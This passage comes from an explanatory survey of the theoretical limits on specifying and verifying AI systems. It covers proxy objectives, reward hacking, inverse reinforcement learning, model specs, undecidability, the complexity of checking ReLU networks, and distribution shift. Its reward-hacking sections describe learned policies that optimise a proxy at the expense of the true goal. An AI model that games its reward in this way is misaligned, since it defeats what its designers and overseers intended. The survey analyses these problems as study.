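In the general theorem, $U(s)$ is the person's utility in state $s$, and $C(s) \le 0$ is the limit on resources. If the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact for every $u$, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, as long as the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The converse also holds. Compactness here means roughly that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when attributes have diminishing returns. The theorem wouldn't apply if one unit of revenue always made up for one unit of well-being and always used the same amount of resources, because the robot could then trade one for the other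 indefinitely without lowering utility.

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the objective omits. This works in the model, but in practice it would require a list of the omitted attributes, which nobody has. Another is to keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision yields steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and always works on the attributes people currently care about most.

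### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies can never mislead. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A policy $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, and its value $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. A true reward and a proxy, with values $J_1$ and $J_2$, are hackable if there are two policies such that

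$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the score and makes the outcome worse.

Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable if the robot always either cleans a given room or doesn't. If the robot can act at random, this proxy is hackable too. It gives 0.6 for cleaning only the attic 60% of the time and 0.5 for always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time, but the owner values the first at 0.6 and the second at 1.5.

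Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant, and a constant reward teaches nothing. The proof is short for robots that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result:

1. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both, since otherwise the rewards would already disagree about a pair.
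2. Let the robot follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises steadily on both rewards.
3. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore ties with the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$ by the true reward, and at some $\lambda = \beta$ by the proxy.
4. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them beats $\pi$ on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable after all. If they are equal for every $\pi$, the rewards rank all policies identically.

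Restricting the robot to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, but if it is restricted to a finite list of policies, there is a proxy that can't be hacked and is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified a degenerate exception. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a proxy without knowing the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because the robot could in principle do more good by solving climate change, but that hardly makes the reward dangerous. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates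 with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as the pressure on the proxy increases. There may then be a single best point at which to stop increasing the pressure, but finding it requires some measurement of the true reward.

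Small errors in a proxy reward can do a lot of damage. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy gives slight credit for reaching a useful intermediate stage, and the policy that maximises average proxy reward stays at that stage instead of going on to the goal. Researchers have also seen many cases of reward hacking in trained systems, so the problem is not only theoretical.

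### Reading the goal from behaviour

If nobody can write the right objective, an algorithm might infer it by watching good drivers. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, is difficult because infinitely many rewards can fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the one observed. Doubling all the rewards leaves the optimal behaviour the same. The observed behaviour may also be too limited to separate two explanations. For example, a driver who stops at every crossing might care about pedestrians or only about fines.

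Watching the driver on an empty road with no police might settle that last question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that more observation can't remove. People plan imperfectly, so their behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it. A driver who follows too closely may enjoy the risk, or may want to be safe but misjudge stopping distances. A driver who seems careful might even want to crash but plan so badly that they never do. If these pairings of goals and planning predict the same behaviour in every situation, no observation can distinguish them. The paper shows that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this either, so the algorithm needs some assumption about what people value that it can't get from observation alone.

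Human feedback can also leave the intended reward ambiguous. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which human raters see only part of what happened, and a reward function can fit all their feedback yet rank the worst action as the best. Combining several kinds of data can remove some of the ambiguity, which is one motivation for *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

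*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter in applications where every plausible reward leads to the same best policy. However, rewards that lead to the same best policy on the roads where the data came from may lead to different ones on other roads, so the ambiguity is most likely to matter under distribution shift.

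### Principles in plain English

Developers of language models also describe the behaviour they want in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec covers how its models should handle conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, and sets defaults for honesty and style (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). It ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of developers who build on its models, and those developers' instructions above the user's (Maginative, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*). An update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The Model Spec consists of prose and examples that no proof tool can read, so OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*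 (2026) uses "formal" only in the everyday sense when it calls the document a "formal framework".

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, according to its acknowledgements (Askell and Carlsmith, *Claude's constitution*). It is 84 pages long and names Claude as its main audience (Shany, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Anthropic uses the text directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026). The constitution relies mainly on principles and the reasons for them, plus a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. The 2023 version was closer to a list of instructions, which Claude struggled to apply to new situations (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic releases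 new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude*, 2026).

A principle covers more cases than a rule, which covers only those its author imagined, but a principle is harder to check because there is more room to argue about whether a given answer violates it.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where model specifications fail. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had three language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. They sent more than 300,000 requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and a classifier scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. At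 least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether disagreement points to faults in the document. Three models judged, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. They drew 1,000 requests from each of three pools, and the table counts "ambiguous" verdicts as failures:

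| Requests | At least one of five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The more the answers vary, the more likely it should be that at least one complies. If all five still fail, it may be that no answer could have complied, and Zhang and colleagues did find contradictions in the Spec that can cause this. The Spec requires models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving risky information, so when a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, helping and refusing can each break a rule.

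The judges agreed with one another only 68% to 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a homeschool science course left out evolution and climate change, one judge passed it because it contained nothing false, while another failed it for the omission. Two careful people might split in the same way. If competent readers can't agree on whether an answer violates a document, the document isn't yet a specification in the sense that verification needs.

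The requests were designed to cause conflict, so the percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The Spec also isn't always at fault when the models all fail on the same request. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec tells them to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between principles here, but the models may simply have broken a reasonably clear rule. OpenAI has revised the Spec since the study.

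### Did ordinary software have specifications?

Learned systems may not be unusual in being hard to specify. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Dodds, who works at the formal verification company Galois, argues that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification of a system outside a few areas such as compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels. He says that the company's clients who claim to have a specification produce two slides or 7,000 pages of prose, and when the system contradicts that document, they often reply that the contradiction doesn't matter.

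His main example is the PDF format. It has an official standard, but the many programs that open PDFs repair faulty files in slightly different ways, and most files in a large collection are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Galois spent several years on a formal specification, which matches neither what PDF readers do nor what people think the readers should do.

Partial specifications are still worth having. Dodds calls a test case a limited specification that is useful immediately, and Wayne, in *Using Formal Methods*, recommends writing several small specifications, each assuming that the rest of the system works. *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods* adds that only someone who wants absolute assurance has to verify everything. Lower levels of a system can also be easier to formalise than its purpose. Panchekha's example is a University of Washington project to verify the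 control software of a neutron-therapy machine. It is possible to prove something useful about when the beam may be on without defining a successful treatment.

Partial specifications are also useful for learned components. SMIRK's rule that pedestrians do not fly catches some of the detector's mistakes without defining a pedestrian. But gaps in the specification matter more for a detector than for ordinary software. If a specification doesn't cover a case, an engineer can read ordinary code to find out what will happen, but nobody can find that out by reading a detector's parameters.

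Dodds expected AI to make proofs easy to produce and leave specification as the obstacle. Wayne says that the inventor of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported in September 2026 that the company's Opus model had used TLA+ to find race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of events. Engineers know how to define that kind of bug precisely. Easier proofs will help much less with the pedestrian detector until someone finds a property worth proving about it.

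## Theorems on what a checker can decide, and at what cost

Once someone has written down a precise property, a checker has to find out whether the system has it. Some theorems show that no checker can do this for every program, and others show that it can take impractically long. These theorems concern every possible program or network, while a developer usually has to verify only one. They therefore do not rule out verifying a particular AI system, though writers on AI safety often cite them as evidence that nobody can.

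### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out whether a program will finish or run forever, given its code and input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose a program $D$ could correctly predict whether any program halts on any given input. Then someone could write a program $G$ that reads another program's code, uses $D$ to predict whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input, and then runs forever if $D$ predicts halting and halts otherwise. When $G$ receives its own code, it halts exactly when $D$ predicts that it won't, so $D$ is wrong about $G$.

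If a program halts, a checker can confirm it by running the program and waiting, but no procedure can confirm every case in which a program never halts. If one could, a checker could run that procedure alongside the program, and one of the two would always finish, which would solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost everything that programs do. Take any property of a program's behaviour, such as never printing the letter X. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program. (Properties of the code itself, such as its length, are exempt.)

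For safety, the argument is short. Suppose a program must never disable a car's brakes. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$, and write a new program that works like this:

1. It runs $M$ on $w$ in isolation, so that nothing $M$ does can affect the car.
2. If that run ever finishes, it disables the brakes.

The new program is safe if and only if $M$ never halts on $w$. A procedure that eventually certified every safe program and no unsafe one would therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which no procedure can do.

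In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues and adds a more concrete example. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does the forbidden thing at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$. But the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, so nobody could certify the program, even though it is short and easy to read.

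### Confirming a violation and confirming compliance

Pérez-Acle treats violations and compliance as separate questions. A procedure "confirms" a group of programs if it eventually accepts every program in the group and never accepts one outside it. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the group.

| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
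|---|---|---|
| Never do the forbidden thing | Yes | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |

To check for the forbidden action, the procedure runs the program and waits for the action to happen. If it hasn't happened after a thousand steps, that doesn't prove it won't happen on the next one.

For eventual answers, waiting doesn't help either way, because a program that hasn't answered yet might still do so, and one that has answered every request so far might ignore the next. Two small programs turn this into a proof:

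- To handle request number $n$, one program runs $M$ for $n$ steps. If $M$ has halted by then, the program goes silent forever, and otherwise it answers. It answers every request only if $M$ never halts, so confirming its compliance would confirm non-halting.
- The other program ignores what the request says, runs $M$, and answers when $M$ halts. It violates the requirement only if $M$ never halts, so confirming its violation would also confirm non-halting.

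Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, so a checker can confirm violations. If the program's total running time is also limited, the checker can confirm compliance too, by running the program until the limit.

The theorem rules out a checker that accepts all the safe programs and no others, but a checker can still certify many safe programs and reject everything else. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel, rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are safe.

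The hard cases may also be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and set aside those whose status was unresolved. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and watching for 128 steps caught all of them. Random programs are a poor guide to the programs that people or AI models write, so this percentage isn't evidence that a particular system is safe, but it does show that a theorem about all programs needn't describe most of them.

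### Complexity and self-modification

Two other papers from 2026 claim broader limits. Each contains a sound theorem and then draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers one interaction at a time. A string $x$ encodes the input, the system's output and the policy that the output must satisfy. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. It is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for a million coin tosses. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound proof system, once $n$ is large enough, the system contains no proof of any statement of the form

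$$x \text{ complies with the policy, and } K(x) > n$$

If the proof system could prove $K(x) > n$ for some $x$ and a large enough $n$, a short program could search through the proofs until it found one of that statement, then print the $x$ in it. The program would need little more than the proof system's rules and the digits of $n$, so $x$ would have a description shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts $K(x) > n$.

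Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant interactions above some level of complexity. However, the difficulty lies in proving that an interaction exceeds that level, which a safety checker does not need to do. Suppose the policy is that the car must never command a speed above 70 km/h. Even if the input is an image with any amount of random detail, the checker only has to compare the commanded speed with 70 km/h. This policy meets the paper's assumption that compliant interactions are plentiful, so it is a counterexample to the conclusion.

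Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. That may be a good design, but if the conclusion of Hasan's argument for it were true, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that, under certain premises, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its safety status after rewriting itself. A rule $\Phi$ turns each program into its rewritten successor, and the proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status under $\Phi$".

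The premises are that the question covers all programs, that a successor's behavior depends only on the original's behavior and not on how its code was written, that $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that does nothing is unsafe and stays unsafe. The last premise is odd for a prohibition such as "never disable the brakes", because a program that does nothing complies with it. The proof doesn't need that premise, however, because Rice's theorem applies whenever some programs keep their safety status and others don't.

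The mistake is in a corollary, which claims that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even when the program itself is known to be safe. The paper's own example contradicts this. A program there is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewrite removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe, but the corollary assumes this is already known.

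Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion, that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, is too strong. A system could rewrite everything except the code that caps its speed, and the cap would survive every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem no longer applies if designers restrict which changes the system can make, and describes this as sacrificing some capacity for self-improvement. So the theorem is a good reason not to expect one method that can vet every self-modification in advance, but it doesn't rule out certifying some systems that modify themselves.

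### One network is a finite object

The theorems so far concern infinite collections of programs with unlimited time and memory. A trained network with fixed weights and inputs of limited length is much simpler. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an ordinary network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If the input is $L$ bits long, a checker can try all $2^L$ possible inputs, so the question is decidable as long as a program can judge each output.

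A decidable property can still take too long to check. Testing every input at a million per second would take about 18 minutes for a network with 30-bit inputs, but about 36,500 years for one with 60-bit inputs. A black-and-white image from SMIRK's camera has about 2.9 million bits. A language model that accepts 100,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about $10^{500{,}000}$ possible inputs.

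A checker can also decide whether an ordinary program with finite memory will ever do a forbidden thing. A program with $m$ bits of memory (including its place in the code) and no outside input has at most $2^m$ states. If it hasn't done the forbidden thing after $2^m$ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever without doing it. For one kilobyte of memory, $2^m$ is about $10^{2466}$. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers aim for closer to $2^{80}$ steps, but even that would take a million computers about 38 years at a billion steps per second each.

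A stronger reply to the impossibility theorems is that developers can choose what to build. Melo and colleagues stress that undecidability applies to *arbitrary* AI systems, and that engineers can assemble a system from parts already proved to preserve the property they want. They describe a filter that runs after the network and replaces any unacceptable output with a default known to be acceptable. For the 70 km/h limit, a line of ordinary code that lowers any higher speed to 70 is enough. The proof covers every input and doesn't depend on the weights, provided the network always returns an output.

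The filter needs a rule that somebody can write down, and nobody has one for "there is a pedestrian in this image". It also needs a safe default action. Braking hard is a poor default for a car, because braking for an obstacle that isn't there can kill people.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system isn't enough, because a system that modifies itself might turn into any of a vast number of finite systems, and its certificate would have to cover them all. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, no algorithm can determine, for every first-order property, whether it holds in all finite structures. But a network with frozen weights doesn't change. Developers who do update a network can stop it and check the new version before switching it on, which takes time but doesn't require a theorem about all finite structures.

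Loops are a more serious complication for current systems. A language model writes one word fragment at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. Nothing guarantees that it will produce one, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An AI agent puts the model inside another loop, in which it can act, look at the results and continue. A proof about one output no longer covers the whole sequence, and if the outer loop has no limit, the system is no longer guaranteed to halt. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter for the whole agent. They acknowledge that this makes the agent's safety decidable but doesn't ensure that the agent is safe.

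### The cost of checking a ReLU network

A cleverer method might be much faster than trying every input. Complexity theorists have studied this possibility mainly for networks built from ReLUs, units that compute $z$, a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, and output $\max(0, z)$. The checker receives a network, a range of permitted inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, both described by linear inequalities. It must determine whether any permitted input produces a forbidden output.

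Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accepted the claim but found and repaired gaps in the proof.

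One gap in the original proof concerned using a bad input as the certificate. Inputs are real numbers, and the proof didn't show that a bad input with a reasonable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange used a list that specifies which ReLUs are on ($z \ge 0$) and which are off. For any given list, each ReLU either passes $z$ through or outputs zero, so the whole network becomes linear and a computer can search for a bad input quickly. Checking can still take a long time because there can be so many lists to search. A network with very few ReLUs is easy to check, but 50 ReLUs already have $2^{50}$ on-off combinations, or about $10^{15}$.

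To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3SAT, the solver must make a formula like this one true by choosing which variables are true:

$$(X_0 \lor X_1 \lor X_2) \land (\lnot X_0 \lor X_1 \lor \lnot X_2) \land (\lnot X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and consists of four kinds of parts:

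- **Not:** $1 - x$ swaps 0 and 1.
- **Or:** $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$ is 1 if at least one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is 1, and 0 if they are all 0.
- **And:** adding up the three bracketed expressions gives 3 only if all of them are true.
- **No cheating:** $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$ is 0 only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1, which excludes inputs that are partly true.

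Now declare it forbidden for the total to be 3 while every "no cheating" part outputs 0. Making $X_1$ and $X_2$ true and the other two false produces this output, so the network is unsafe. In general, such a network is unsafe if and only if its formula has a solution. A fast checker for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all 3SAT puzzles fast. (The "no cheating" part was the other gap, because Katz and colleagues' version let through every number between 0 and 1.)

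Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Making a network shallower therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be easy to check.

Violations and compliance also differ in how hard they are to verify. A single bad input proves that a network is unsafe, but no known kind of short certificate can prove the safety of every safe network. Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that proving safety is co-NP-complete.

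These results assume that the network computes with exact numbers, but computers round them. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that the problem is PSPACE-complete for rounded arithmetic when specifications refer to individual bits. Researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, so finite arithmetic, which makes the problem decidable, may also make it harder.

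### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness requires only that *some* networks are hard to check. The network above encodes a logic puzzle, and nobody would train it for a practical task such as detecting pedestrians.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that the difficulty of checking hard networks does not generally depend on their exact weights, and that a little random noise does not generally remove it. The proof starts from Boolean formulas that either can be satisfied or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The gap between safe and unsafe networks then grows with the size of the formula, and noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 on every weight is very unlikely to close it. Therefore no exact checker can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless fast randomised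 algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

The starting network in this theorem is still a worst case. Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard to check, and lists conditions that might make checking easy, including a fixed number of inputs, a limited number of ReLUs that can switch on or off within the permitted range, and training that leaves a wide margin of safety.

The time needed to check a ReLU network can grow exponentially with its number of inputs. The network divides its input space into regions and is linear in each, so a checker can go through the regions one by one. With $d$ inputs, $n$ units in each hidden layer and $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer, this takes on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, multiplied by some smaller factors. For one hidden layer of 100 units, that is about $10^{10}$ steps with five inputs and $10^{40}$ with twenty.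 *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time. Even approximating the network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. A small controller that reads a handful of sensors is therefore a much more promising target for verification than a network that processes camera images.

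Developers can also accept a checker that sometimes gives no answer. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and a complete one always reaches an answer if given enough time. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), complete verifiers rely on a search that can take exponential time, while incomplete ones use a faster approximation. Proofs from a sound but incomplete verifier are just as reliable, but it will fail to prove some true properties. Only experiments can show how well either kind works on trained networks.

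*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses hardness results to support a broader claim, that certifying an AI system across open-ended conditions is "generally infeasible". One is Yao's proof that verifying a strict safety requirement is co-NP-complete for sufficiently expressive policies. If the usual assumptions hold, no fast method works for every such policy. The proof doesn't show that any particular policy is hard to check, let alone one that its developers designed to be easy to check. The paper also says that narrower problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Its broad claim may still be right, but mainly because nobody can specify the property to be checked or the conditions under which it must hold, and not because of co-NP-completeness.

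Some pessimism about testing is justified, however, because standard cryptographic assumptions imply that some networks have faults that no efficient test can detect.

### What follows for a deployed network

| Result | Premises | What follows for a deployed network |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | One method must handle every program, with unlimited time and memory | Nothing directly, if the weights are fixed and the inputs limited. No method can vet every program that an agent might write and run without a time limit |
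| Violations of a prohibition are confirmable, but compliance isn't | As above, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time | Watching the system can prove it unsafe. A clean record doesn't prove it safe, but a proof about this particular network still might |
| No proof that a case both complies and has very high complexity | A fixed, sound proof system | Nothing, if a program can check the policy directly |
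| No algorithm predicts whether safety status survives every self-modification | All programs, and a rewrite that changes the status of some but not others | Nothing while the weights stay frozen. Otherwise, restrict the changes or check each new version before use |
| Finite systems are decidable | Fixed weights, inputs of limited length, a guaranteed stop and a property that a program can test | An exact answer exists in principle, but trying every input is hopeless for images or long texts |
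| Checking ReLU networks is NP-complete | Exact arithmetic and linear inequalities; the problem is slow only if P ≠ NP | No method is fast for every network, but this one may be easy, especially if it has few inputs |
| Random noise doesn't remove the difficulty | A worst-case starting network, and NP problems with no fast randomised solution | Adding noise to the weights doesn't guarantee a fast check. The theorem doesn't predict how long a trained network will take |

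## Theorems on learning when the data change after deployment

Developers can measure how often a network is wrong even when nobody can write down the property that a proof would need. Statistical theorems turn that measurement into a guarantee about future errors, provided that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, which is often not true after deployment.

### The guarantee when nothing changes

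Suppose a team has finished training a pedestrian detector and tests it on $n$ labelled images that it has never used before. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the last term is 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points. If the detector got 0.7% of the test images wrong, its true error is at most about 1.9%. Bounding the error on both sides widens the margin to about 1.4 points. The theorem holds for any network and any kind of image.

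It has three conditions. The team must fix the network before looking at the test images. The images must be independent, so 10,000 consecutive frames from one drive don't qualify. They must also come from the same distribution as the images the detector will receive in use. A careful team can meet the first two conditions but can't ensure the third, because the images from use don't exist yet.

"True error" has no meaning without a distribution. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make this explicit by defining a network's error as

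$$\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \ne f(x)\}\; O_p(x)$$

The network's error rate is the sum of $O_p(x)$ over every input $x$ for which the network's answer $N(x)$ differs from the right answer $f(x)$. $O_p(x)$ is the operational profile, the probability that input $x$ turns up in use. This sum is treated as the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in IEC 61508. The error rate can therefore change when the operational profile changes, even if the network stays the same.

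Suppose the detector errs on 0.5% of common scenes and 20% of rare ones. If 1% of scenes are rare, the overall error is

$$0.99 \times 0.5\% + 0.01 \times 20\% \approx 0.70\%$$

If rare scenes rise to 10% of the total, it becomes

$$0.90 \times 0.5\% + 0.10 \times 20\% = 2.45\%$$

The detector's error on each kind of scene is unchanged, but its overall error is three and a half times as high and exceeds the 1.9% that the test seemed to guarantee.

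### Covariate, label and concept shift

Theorists classify shifts by what stays fixed. Write $x$ for the image and $y$ for the right answer.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example for the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(x)$, how often each image occurs | $p(y \mid x)$, the right answer for a given image | Developers train the detector by day and the car drives at night |
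| Label | $p(y)$, how often there is a pedestrian | $p(x \mid y)$, what scenes with and without pedestrians look like | A closed footpath sends more people across the road |
| Concept | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | The carmaker decides that scooter riders count as pedestrians |

A label shift can change the best response to an ambiguous image. Suppose a dark smudge at the kerb appears in 1% of the images with a pedestrian and 1% of those without. If 10% of all images contain a pedestrian, then so do 10% of the images with a smudge. If half of all images contain a pedestrian, then so do half of those with a smudge, and the car should respond to the smudge much more cautiously.

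Label shift is relatively easy to correct. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates the new share of each label without labelling any new data. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 90% of images with a pedestrian and 10% of those without. On a new route, it raises an alarm on 26% of images. If $q$ is the new share of images with a pedestrian, then $0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.26$, so $q$ is 20%.

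The calculation assumes that pedestrians on the new route look like those on the old one. If the new route passes a school and the detector finds only 60% of the children, the same 26% alarm rate would mean that pedestrians appear in 32% of images, but the formula would still give 20%. Real shifts often combine types of shift in this way, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that other researchers have criticised the assumptions of pure covariate shift and pure label shift as insufficient for common tasks.

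### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that doesn't require a pure type of shift. Call the training distribution the source $S$ and the distribution in use the target $T$. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that training could have produced. Then every classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S, T) + \lambda$$

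- **Source error**, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the error rate on the source, which an ordinary test estimates.
- **Divergence**, $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$, measures how differently the two distributions look to classifiers in $H$. Take any two of these classifiers and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. The term is the largest such difference over all pairs.
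- **Joint error**, $\lambda$, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. The classifier $h$ can be wrong on the target only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ more often on the target than on the source, and they disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound. With a source error of 0.7%, a divergence term of 3% and a joint error of 1%, the target error is at most 4.7%.

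Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training another classifier to tell source images from target images. The harder they are to tell apart, the smaller the divergence. For a large neural network, however, the estimate is often useless. If $H$ is flexible enough, it contains two networks that agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night-time one. The divergence term for a move from day to night is then 100%, and the bound permits any error rate, even if the detector works well at night.

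Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds a term that grows with the VC dimension of $H$, a measure of its flexibility. If that dimension equalled SMIRK's 7.5 million parameters, this term alone would exceed 100% until the developers had collected over five billion unlabelled images from each distribution. The bound is more useful for understanding what adaptation depends on than for calculating an error rate.

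The joint error is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the correct labels in the target. Suppose the camera picks up dark upright shapes beside the road at night. In one town they are people waiting to cross, and in another they are wheelie bins. If the images from both towns look the same, no one can tell from unlabelled data which town the car is in, however much data there is.

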